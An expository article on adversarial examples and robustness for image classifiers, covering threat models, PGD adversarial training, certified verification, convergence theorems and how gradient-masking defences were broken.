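# Adversarial training and formal robustness certificates for large neural networks

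## The worst-case loss, and bounding it from below and above

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture, compute a score for each of a fixed list of classes, and predict the class with the highest score. A change to the pixels too faint for a person to see can be enough to change that prediction. Researchers have responded with adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images so that it learns to classify them correctly, and certification, which tries to prove, for a given image, that no small alteration can change the prediction. Adversarial training is fairly easy to apply to a large network, but it doesn't rule out that a better-chosen alteration would still work. A proof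 does rule this out, but is hard to obtain for a large network.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 (where pixels run from 0 to 1) made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. A network's behaviour under random noise is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under the worst-case change.

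### The threat model and the min-max objective

The worst change to an input depends on which changes are allowed. The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. It nearly always contains every change δ whose size, in some norm, is at most a radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single coordinate), the attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length), the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little, as long as the length of the whole change is at most ε. Radii in this literature tend to be values such as 2/255 or 8/255 because of how images are stored. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often use 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, which makes a radius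 of 8/255 equal to eight of the smallest steps that the file can record.

Researchers also usually assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, treats this as the strongest case. The norm and the radius are conventions. A picture rotated by a few degrees looks much the same to a person but typically lies far outside any of these sets, so a claim of robustness covers only the stated set of changes.

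Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put training against such an attacker into the form that is now standard. Write θ for the network's weights, S for the threat model, and L(θ, x, y) for the loss on input x with correct label y, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The aim is then

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

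where E is the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation: with the weights held fixed, find the allowed change that gives the highest loss. That is the attacker's problem. The defender's problem is the minimisation outside, choosing weights for which the average of these worst cases is low.

A small enough worst-case loss guarantees that the prediction is correct under every allowed change to the input. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If this loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. If the inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss at a given input, is below 0.69, then no allowed change to that input can make the prediction wrong. The expected worst-case loss gives a weaker guarantee across inputs.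 If it is 0.07, at most about a tenth of inputs can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more.

All of this assumes that someone has computed the inner maximum, or at least an upper bound on it. The average loss that an attack reaches is not guaranteed to be either one, because, as Mądry and colleagues state, one can never be certain that a given attack finds the most damaging example.

The worst-case loss of a linear model can be computed exactly. If the score is w·x, a change δ adds w·δ to it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the score shifts most when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this shift is εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain how changes that are negligible at each pixel can add up to a large effect when there are enough pixels. They also applied this sign rule to a logistic regression that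 distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, which is the true worst case because the sign rule solves the inner maximisation exactly.

Deep networks lose this exactness because of their nonlinear units. The most common is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive value unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is inactive). In a network with many layers of these units, the loss as a function of the input can have many separate local maxima, and there is no formula for the highest.

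### A network small enough to solve by hand

A very small network shows what goes wrong. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

Let s = h1 + h2 be the score of the wrong class, and let the correct class have a constant score c. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which here is c − s. The prediction is correct while the margin is positive. The input is the origin and the threat model is ℓ∞ with ε = 1, so the attacker may choose any point in the square [−1, 1]². At the origin s is 0, and we want to find how large the attacker can make it.

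Each unit is either active or inactive, which leaves four cases:

- Both active: s = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2.
- Only h1 active: s = x1 + x2, at most 2.
- Only h2 active: s = x1 − x2, at most 2.
- Neither active: s = 0.

The exact maximum is 2, and the attacker reaches it anywhere on the right-hand edge of the square, for instance at (1, 0). The smallest margin is c − 2, so the origin is robust at ε = 1 whenever c exceeds 2.

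Now suppose that c is 1.5, so the origin is not robust. A search that tries only the point (0.5, 0.5) gets s = 1 and a margin of 0.5, so it misses the failure at (1, 0), where the margin is −0.5. Following the gradient can do worse. In the quarter of the square where x1 is less than −|x2|, both units are inactive and the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there stays at s = 0. Whatever point a search ends on, the maximum of s is at least the value of s there, so an attack gives a lower bound on the inner maximum. This also holds for projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back into the allowed set after each one.

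An upper bound can be found without evaluating s at any particular point. Neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can exceed 2 inside the square, so h1 and h2 are each at most 2 and s is at most 4. This bound is loose because h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). It is a crude example of a relaxation, which replaces the set of values the units can take together with a larger set over which the maximum is easy to compute. Enlarging the set can never lower the maximum, so the result is a valid upper bound. It proves the origin robust when c = 5 but is too loose to do so when c = 3, even though the origin is robust in that case too.

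### Three accuracies

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that, in general, the loss an attack reaches is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the upper bound from a relaxation. Adversarial training lowers the attack loss, and certified training lowers the upper bound.

The same chain holds for accuracies, which are what papers report. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which someone has a certificate at a stated ε, meaning a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction. Every certified input is truly robust, and every truly robust input survives any attack. Hence

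certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy,

so long as all three refer to the same network, the same test inputs and the same threat model. For networks of realistic size nobody knows the middle term. One can only squeeze it from the two sides, and how tight the squeeze is varies enormously.

Melis and colleagues trained two seven-layer networks of the same design to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first had only adversarial training. The second learned from the first, and its training objective included a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and with a verifier.

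| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| With an upper bound in the objective | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

True robust accuracy lies within a window of 0.85 percentage points for the network trained with the upper bound, but could be anywhere from about 0 to 42% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but these figures don't establish that, because 41.99% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. The "about 0" is a rough estimate, based on the verifier proving none of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds. If a fifth of the network's images were certifiable, ten such failures in a row would still happen about one time in ten. The estimate is believable because the same thing happened in all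 five combinations of dataset and radius tested.

### Soundness, completeness and their price

A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether a given input is robust. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every input one way or the other. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define completeness slightly differently, as certifying every input that is in fact robust. For a sound verifier this comes to the same thing, since a refusal to certify then implies that a counterexample exists. Their version has one instructive consequence. Take an ordinary attack and declare robust every input on which it fails. By their definition this procedure is complete, because on a robust input there is nothing to find. It just isn't sound, and soundness is the part that a certificate needs. (They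 add a warning that soundness proofs concern the network as a function of real numbers, which is not quite the floating-point program that people run.)

Li and colleagues define the verifier's task in terms of margins. For each wrong class, the verifier finds the minimum of the correct score minus the wrong score over the threat model, and it certifies the input if all these minima are positive. A verifier that solves this problem exactly is complete. One that only bounds the minima from below is sound but usually incomplete, so when it fails to verify an input, the input may be fragile or the bound may be loose. Li and colleagues also distinguish deterministic certificates from probabilistic ones, which come from random sampling and have a small preset chance of error, such as 0.1%.

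Complete verification becomes harder as networks grow. The hand calculation above went through four cases for two ReLUs, and with n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so any complete method probably takes exponential time in the worst case. The paper's solver handled networks of 8 layers and 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, an order of magnitude larger than earlier tools could handle, because it could leave most of the ReLUs unsplit during the search. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact one would.

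A complete verifier is therefore certain to reach an answer only "given enough time", and in practice time is limited. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the annual competition for these tools, where an instance can end in a proof, a counterexample, or neither, and the time limits on a whole benchmark may add up to at most six hours. A correct answer scores 10 points, a timeout scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation, because they generally don't know the right answer beforehand.

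### What counts as large

A network can be large in several ways, and each causes different problems. More units give an exact solver more cases to check, and more layers let the slack in a relaxation build up further. More input dimensions let the attacker spread a change over more coordinates. More classes mean more margins to keep positive (9 for ten classes, 999 for a thousand). Size is usually summarized by the number of parameters. ResNet-50, a common network for ImageNet photographs, has about 25 million, and large language models have thousands of times more.

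The image datasets make a convenient ladder. The last column below gives the ℓ∞ radius that follows from an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.

| Dataset | Input size | Dimension d | Classes | ℓ∞ radius from ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 9.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 10 | 4.6/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 200 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.66/255 |

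Li and colleagues listed the largest dataset that each family of methods had reached. Complete verifiers had reached CIFAR-10, and the most scalable deterministic relaxations had reached TinyImageNet. Only randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, had reached ImageNet. The best-known certificates from randomised smoothing are in the ℓ2 norm, while most work on relaxations uses ℓ∞, so comparing the two requires converting between norms.

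By the Pythagorean theorem, a change that moves each of d coordinates by ε has Euclidean length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore implies ℓ∞ robustness only up to r/√d. For a 224 × 224 × 3 image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.66/255. The network might be robust to larger ℓ∞ changes, but that would need a separate proof. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate at ε is also an ℓ2 certificate at ε, because a change of Euclidean length ε moves no coordinate by more than ε.

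*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) reports 56% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a smoothed ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 radius of 127/255. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside that ℓ2 ball has radius 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so as an ℓ∞ guarantee the certificate covers no change to a stored image. As an ℓ2 guarantee, it covers one-step changes to any 16,000 or so of the image's 150,528 values. To cover the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 that is customary on CIFAR-10, an ImageNet classifier would need an ℓ2 certificate of radius 12, but the largest radius for which the paper tabulates ImageNet results is 3.5.

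## Adversarial training with an approximate inner maximisation

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly at every step of training a deep network, so adversarial training uses the result of an attack instead. Mądry and colleagues chose PGD as the attack, and their procedure became the standard one. For each batch of training images, under an ℓ∞ threat model of radius ε, it goes as follows:

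1. **Random start.** Add to every pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε, which moves the image to a random point of the allowed cube.
2. **Signed gradient step.** With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign: x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).
3. **Projection.** Wherever a pixel value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest allowed value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
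4. **Weight update.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and take an ordinary training step: θ ← θ − η · ∇θL(θ, x, y), where η is the step size.

The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is the same as decreasing the negative of the loss. The sign rule in step 2 solves the linear case exactly. PGD applies it repeatedly, on the assumption that the loss is close to linear across each small step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies it once, with a step of size ε from the unaltered image.

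On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. Their wide residual network then correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 50.0% under the same seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The same architecture trained on unaltered images scored 95.2% on unaltered test images and 3.5% under the twenty-step attack. The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% means that, for at least 4.2% of the test images, the seven-step attack missed an adversarial example that the twenty-step attack found. Later attacks found more.

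### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

The weight update treats the altered image as if it were a fixed training example. It isn't fixed, because the worst alteration depends on the weights and shifts when they change. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which one may ignore this. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss when the change is δ, and φ(θ) for the maximum of g over the threat model. Suppose that the threat model is a compact set (the cube is), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. Then, when the weights move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

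φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θg(θ, δ*),

where δ* runs over all the changes that attain the maximum. If there is only one such change, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that worst-case input. The weight update is then a correct step of gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

The theorem requires a smooth loss and exact maximisers, and it yields a gradient only if the maximiser is unique. ReLU networks are not smooth, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training should never hit the kinks because they form a set of measure zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to non-smooth losses but still requires at least one exact maximiser.

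Mądry and colleagues claimed in an appendix that, even if the maximiser is not unique, the negative of a nonzero gradient at any exact maximiser is a direction in which φ falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is false. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives a short counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Take one weight θ, let δ range over [−1, 1], and let g = θδ. The maximum is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ attains it, so we may pick δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. The update then moves θ to −η, and φ rises from 0 to η for any step size η > 0.

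In the original proof, Mądry and colleagues set h equal to the gradient, found that φ rises in that direction, and mistakenly concluded that it falls in the opposite one. This inference is valid for a differentiable function. With several maximisers, the formula takes the largest rate among them separately for each direction, so φ can rise in both directions, as |θ| does from zero.

In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no direction would have helped. The error does more harm when there is room to improve. Suppose a network has two weights, and two changes to the image both attain the maximum loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against (2, 1) lowers the loss for the first change at a rate of 5 but raises it for the second at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step in the direction (0, −1) would have lowered both. Latorre and colleagues' replacement method,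 Danskin's Descent Direction, is designed to find such steps. It takes several adversarial examples and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, finds the best weighted combination of their gradients. Here that is one third of (2, 1) plus two thirds of (−1, 1), which is (0, 1).

Near-ties also cause trouble, even if exact ties are rare. If the loss at the second change is 0.01 lower than at the first, the maximiser is unique and Danskin's gradient is correct, but any η above 0.01 still raises the worst-case loss. Near-ties seem common, since Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starting points on the same image end well apart, at similar losses.

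It is less clear whether this hurts training in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with their method and that training was more stable. They also report that PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of the values inside a network), and that current theory can't explain why. These are the networks people mostly use, so the correction removes a proof but gives little reason to abandon PGD training.

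### Lowering a lower bound

A more serious gap is that PGD usually doesn't return a maximiser. Mądry and colleagues answered that if PGD stops at a local maximum, one can shrink the threat model to a region where that point has the highest loss, and apply the theorem there. The update then lowers the worst-case loss over that smaller region. But the region differs from image to image and from step to step, and nobody knows how much of the threat model it covers.

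An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the worst-case loss. For example, in the two-unit network from the previous section with c = 1.5, both hidden units are inactive at (−0.5, 0), so the gradient there is zero and PGD started at that point never moves. The attack ends with s = 0 and a margin of 1.5, even though the prediction is wrong at (1, 0).

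Suppose training also adjusts the output weights a1 and a2, which both start at 1, so the wrong class scores s = a1h1 + a2h2. The gradient of s with respect to (a1, a2) is (h1, h2). At the point where PGD stopped, this gradient is (0, 0) and the gradients for the weights going into the hidden units are also zero, so the update changes none of these weights. At (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), and an update would reduce both output weights. Once they fall below 0.75, s can't reach 1.5 anywhere in the square and the origin is robust. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes the same failure more generally, where a point mistaken for the maximiser can give a zero direction and stall training.

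In this network, random starts fix the problem. Only a quarter of the square is flat, and from anywhere else PGD climbs to s = 2 if it has enough steps. Ten random starts would all fail about once in a million tries. Real networks have thousands of input dimensions, so whether restarts work equally well there has to be tested.

### How hard is the inner problem in practice?

Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of several test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the allowed cube around the image, letting each run continue until the loss levelled off. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far from each other as random points in the cube, so there seem to be many separate local maxima of nearly equal height.

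From this they conjectured that PGD is about as good as any first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where security holds against adversaries with limited computing time. They noted that the experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

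The caveat matters more than the number of restarts suggests, because 100,000 random starts could easily have missed a higher maximum. They would very probably find one that PGD can reach from more than 0.003% of starting points. But CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so even a box with sides 99% as long as the cube's fills only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its volume. Random starts would almost never land in a basin that size. It is unknown whether trained networks have high maxima with such basins.

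In the same paper, PGD plainly failed when Mądry and colleagues switched to the ℓ2 norm. It could not find adversarial examples for their MNIST network even at a radius of 4.5, which is enough to change what digit a person would read. An attack that used only the network's predictions showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD's results suggested. The likely cause is the first layer, which had learned to threshold pixels with units of the form ReLU(αx − β). Such a unit has zero gradient for any pixel below the threshold, like the flat quarter of the square in the toy network.

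Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which weighs against the evidence from restarts. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Proofs of this kind construct networks whose units encode a logical formula, and there is no particular reason to expect training on photographs to produce similar ones. The result is therefore compatible with PGD finding the true maximum on every trained network, but it means that we can't assume this for ReLU networks in general.

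Hardness also affects attackers and defenders differently. An attacker can check an adversarial example with a single pass through the network. There is no comparably short way, in general, to check that none exists, so even if PGD always found the maximum, the defender would have no proof that it had.

An attack that works well on one network may work badly on the next, because training changes the network in response to the attack. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points the attack reaches. It can do this by making the network robust, or by changing the loss surface so that the attack fails to find the high-loss points that remain.

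### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

This happens dramatically when the training attack is FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Its test accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% under PGD with only seven steps. Mądry and colleagues attribute these results to the very restricted set of altered images that FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise.

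The average training loss on FGSM examples was about 0.0056. Because FGSM is a weak attack, this loss does not give an upper bound on the fraction of training images that have an adversarial example. If it were the true worst-case loss, the log 2 argument in the previous section would show that at most 0.8% of them do.

A function of one variable shows how such a network can arise. Suppose the wrong class has score s(x) = x − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) for x in [−1, 1], with the unaltered input at 0. The score rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The gradient at 0 points to the right, so FGSM jumps to x = 1, where s is again 0. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the peak. FGSM training penalises a high score only at x = 1, so it leaves the peak at x = 0.5 in place. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear over the whole cube. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM then finds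 nearly the same points as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

Wong, Rice and Kolter named the collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They found that FGSM training can match PGD training with a fraction of the computation if each attack starts from a random point of the cube. But in some runs, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to zero, even on the training images. The network had overfitted to the attack, whereas overfitting usually means doing well on training data and badly on new data. To prevent this, they tested the network against PGD during training and stopped when its accuracy fell. This works only because PGD is a stronger attack than the one used for training, so someone who already trains with the strongest attack they have can't run the same check.

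A weak search does not always hurt. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training data) and PGD after that, and the final network was more robust than with PGD throughout. They also proposed a measure of how well an attack has converged. At a point x reached from the original image x⁰, it is

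c(x) = ε‖∇L‖₁ − (x − x⁰) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of its coordinates. This is how much further the loss could rise within the cube if it were linear. Their training method starts with loosely converged attacks and tightens the requirement as training goes on. On the wide CIFAR-10 network it achieved 48.7% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, against 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network, at the cost of about two points of clean accuracy.

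Attacks with lower c tended to be stronger in these experiments, but c = 0 does not imply a global maximum. In the toy network, the gradient at (−0.5, 0) is zero, so c is also zero, which by this measure means the attack has fully converged.

The inner search may also maximise the wrong quantity. An attacker wants a wrong prediction, but PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, and Cevher points out that higher cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong prediction. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At the first, the correct class has probability 0.2 and the other nine have about 0.09 each, so the prediction is still correct, with a cross-entropy of 1.61. At the second, the correct class has probability 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An exact maximiser of cross-entropy would choose the first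 point, where the prediction is correct.

Cevher and his co-authors instead run a separate search for each wrong class, looking for the perturbation that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. They then train on the perturbation with the largest difference. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy under attack on test images did not peak and then decline as training continued, as it often does in PGD training. The number of searches per image grows with the number of classes.

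### Which loss do the convergence theorems bound?

Several papers prove that adversarial training converges. Some of the theorems concern the worst-case loss, while others concern only the loss under the attack used in training, and it is not always clear from the abstract which loss a theorem covers.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study very wide ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. For any attack A, they show that at some point in training

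(loss under A) ≤ (lowest worst-case loss of any network in the region) + τ,

where the region contains all weights within a set distance of the starting values and τ is as small as one likes, provided that the network is wide enough. The right-hand side contains a worst-case loss, but for a different network, the best in the region. For the trained network the theorem bounds only the loss under A.

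The proof shows why the result can't be stronger. Near its starting weights, a very wide network is almost linear in those weights, so the loss on any fixed set of altered images is almost convex in the weights. The attack supplies new images at every step, which makes this an online learning problem, where the learner faces a new loss function each round. Results from that field show that gradient descent will do nearly as well on this sequence of images as any fixed network in the region. That includes the most robust network in the region, whose loss on the attacked images is at most its own worst-case loss. Gradient descent's loss on those images is therefore at most slightly higher than that worst-case loss.

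The theorem does not require a strong attack. Gao and colleagues explicitly allow an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged, in which case the theorem applies to ordinary training, which gives negligible robustness. They conclude in the abstract that adversarial training "finds a robust classifier", but in the body they add "under a given attack algorithm" and list the extension to other attacks as an open problem.

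The required widths are also far from practical. The theorem requires a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where H is the number of layers and R sets the size of the region. With ten layers, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, this is 10²³ units per layer, up to an unspecified constant. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) stays in the same regime but drops the deep-network proof's step of pulling the weights back into the region after each update. A more basic concern is that the regime may not resemble real training. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) observes that theorems of this type may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn features.

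Another result from Gao and colleagues does concern true robustness, though it is about capacity, not training. If a family of networks can fit any labels on any n well-separated points and keep those labels throughout a small ball around each point, its VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, must be at least of order nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. Fitting the points alone requires a VC dimension of only about n log n. This agrees with experiments by Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, widening the network tenfold reduced the final training loss under PGD from 1.11 to 0.02.

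Wang and colleagues prove that if every attack reaches c(x) ≤ κ, the squared gradient of the true worst-case loss, averaged over training, shrinks towards a floor proportional to κ. Training therefore gets close to a stationary point, where small changes to the network's weights don't change the worst-case loss to first order, but the loss there may still be high.

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input within the cube. A strongly concave function curves downwards everywhere and has a single maximum, which gradient steps will find. The assumption therefore guarantees the exact, unique maximiser that Danskin's theorem needs, but it also assumes away the difficulty of finding one for deep networks.

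No ReLU network trained with cross-entropy satisfies Wang and colleagues' assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the input. As long as the same units stay active, every score is a linear function of the input. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so within each such region the loss is also convex in the input. Mądry and colleagues also found many separate maxima with lower loss between them, which is further evidence against the assumption. Wang and colleagues justify it by a link to distributional robustness, which does make the inner problem solvable for smooth networks and small enough perturbations.

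In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) prove a similar theorem for a faster training method. They treat the layers of a network as successive moments in time and the attack as a disturbance that occurs only at the start. Because the disturbance enters at the first layer, the method can compute the gradient through the later layers once, hold it fixed, and take several low-compute attack steps using only the first layer.

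The theorem again bounds the gradient of the true worst-case loss. The bound has one error term that shrinks as the total number of attack steps grows, and another that grows with the square of the number of steps taken on each frozen gradient, because the frozen gradient goes out of date. Taking too many steps on each frozen gradient should therefore make the results worse, and Seidman and colleagues found this in an experiment. But they too assume strong concavity, and their smoothness conditions exclude ReLU units.

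These convergence theorems are about loss on the training images, and a low training loss may not carry over to new images. The wide network's final PGD training loss of 0.02 means the attack fooled it on at most about 3% of the training images. On test images, the same attack reduced its accuracy to 50%.

Recent theory has made more progress on performance on new data, but for much simpler models. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, by Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, describes exactly what adversarial training converges to when the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow in a fixed ratio. The classifiers are linear, so a formula solves the inner maximisation without an attack.

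## What attack evaluations can establish

Researchers usually judge a trained network's robustness by attacking it. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust on a particular image, because it produces an altered version that the network gets wrong. A failed attack doesn't show whether the image has no adversarial example within the threat model or the search missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

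Accuracy under attack overstates true robust accuracy by an amount that depends on how likely the attack was to find an adversarial example if one existed. Many papers proposing defences used attacks that turned out to be very unlikely to find existing adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking

The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial inputs. Rescaling a network's scores can produce it without any training. Suppose a network scores the correct class 5 points above every other class, and we then multiply all its scores by 100. The ranking of the classes stays the same at every input, so the network has the same adversarial examples. But the gap is now 500 points, and the wrong classes get probabilities of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Every term in the cross-entropy gradient is multiplied by either one of these probabilities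 or one minus the probability of the correct class. In 32-bit arithmetic, all of these factors round to zero, so PGD stays where it started.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The defence classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and 79.67% under a strong attack on the cross-entropy loss. Other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD would have exposed most of the weakness.

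Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and they found a way around each of the three causes they identified.

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Every value between 0.6 and 0.7 gets the same code, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence by running the real encoding on the forward pass and using the derivative of a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the originally reported 50% to 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

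Other defences add randomness. One resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice is wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The defence's inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible.

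A third group of defenses runs a long iterative computation on the image before classifying it, and gradients vanish or explode when backpropagated through that computation. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model to clean up the image. Its reported accuracy of 46% fell to 9%.

These cases come from a survey of defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The survey covered all nine that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the other kept 15% under attacks of about half the radius.

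Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, succeeds more often than an attack that uses the gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. (Once every pixel may move by half its range, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey.)
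- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy when its inventors attacked it with full access to the network, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. An attacker with full access could also have used those examples, so the 80% was an overestimate. An attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

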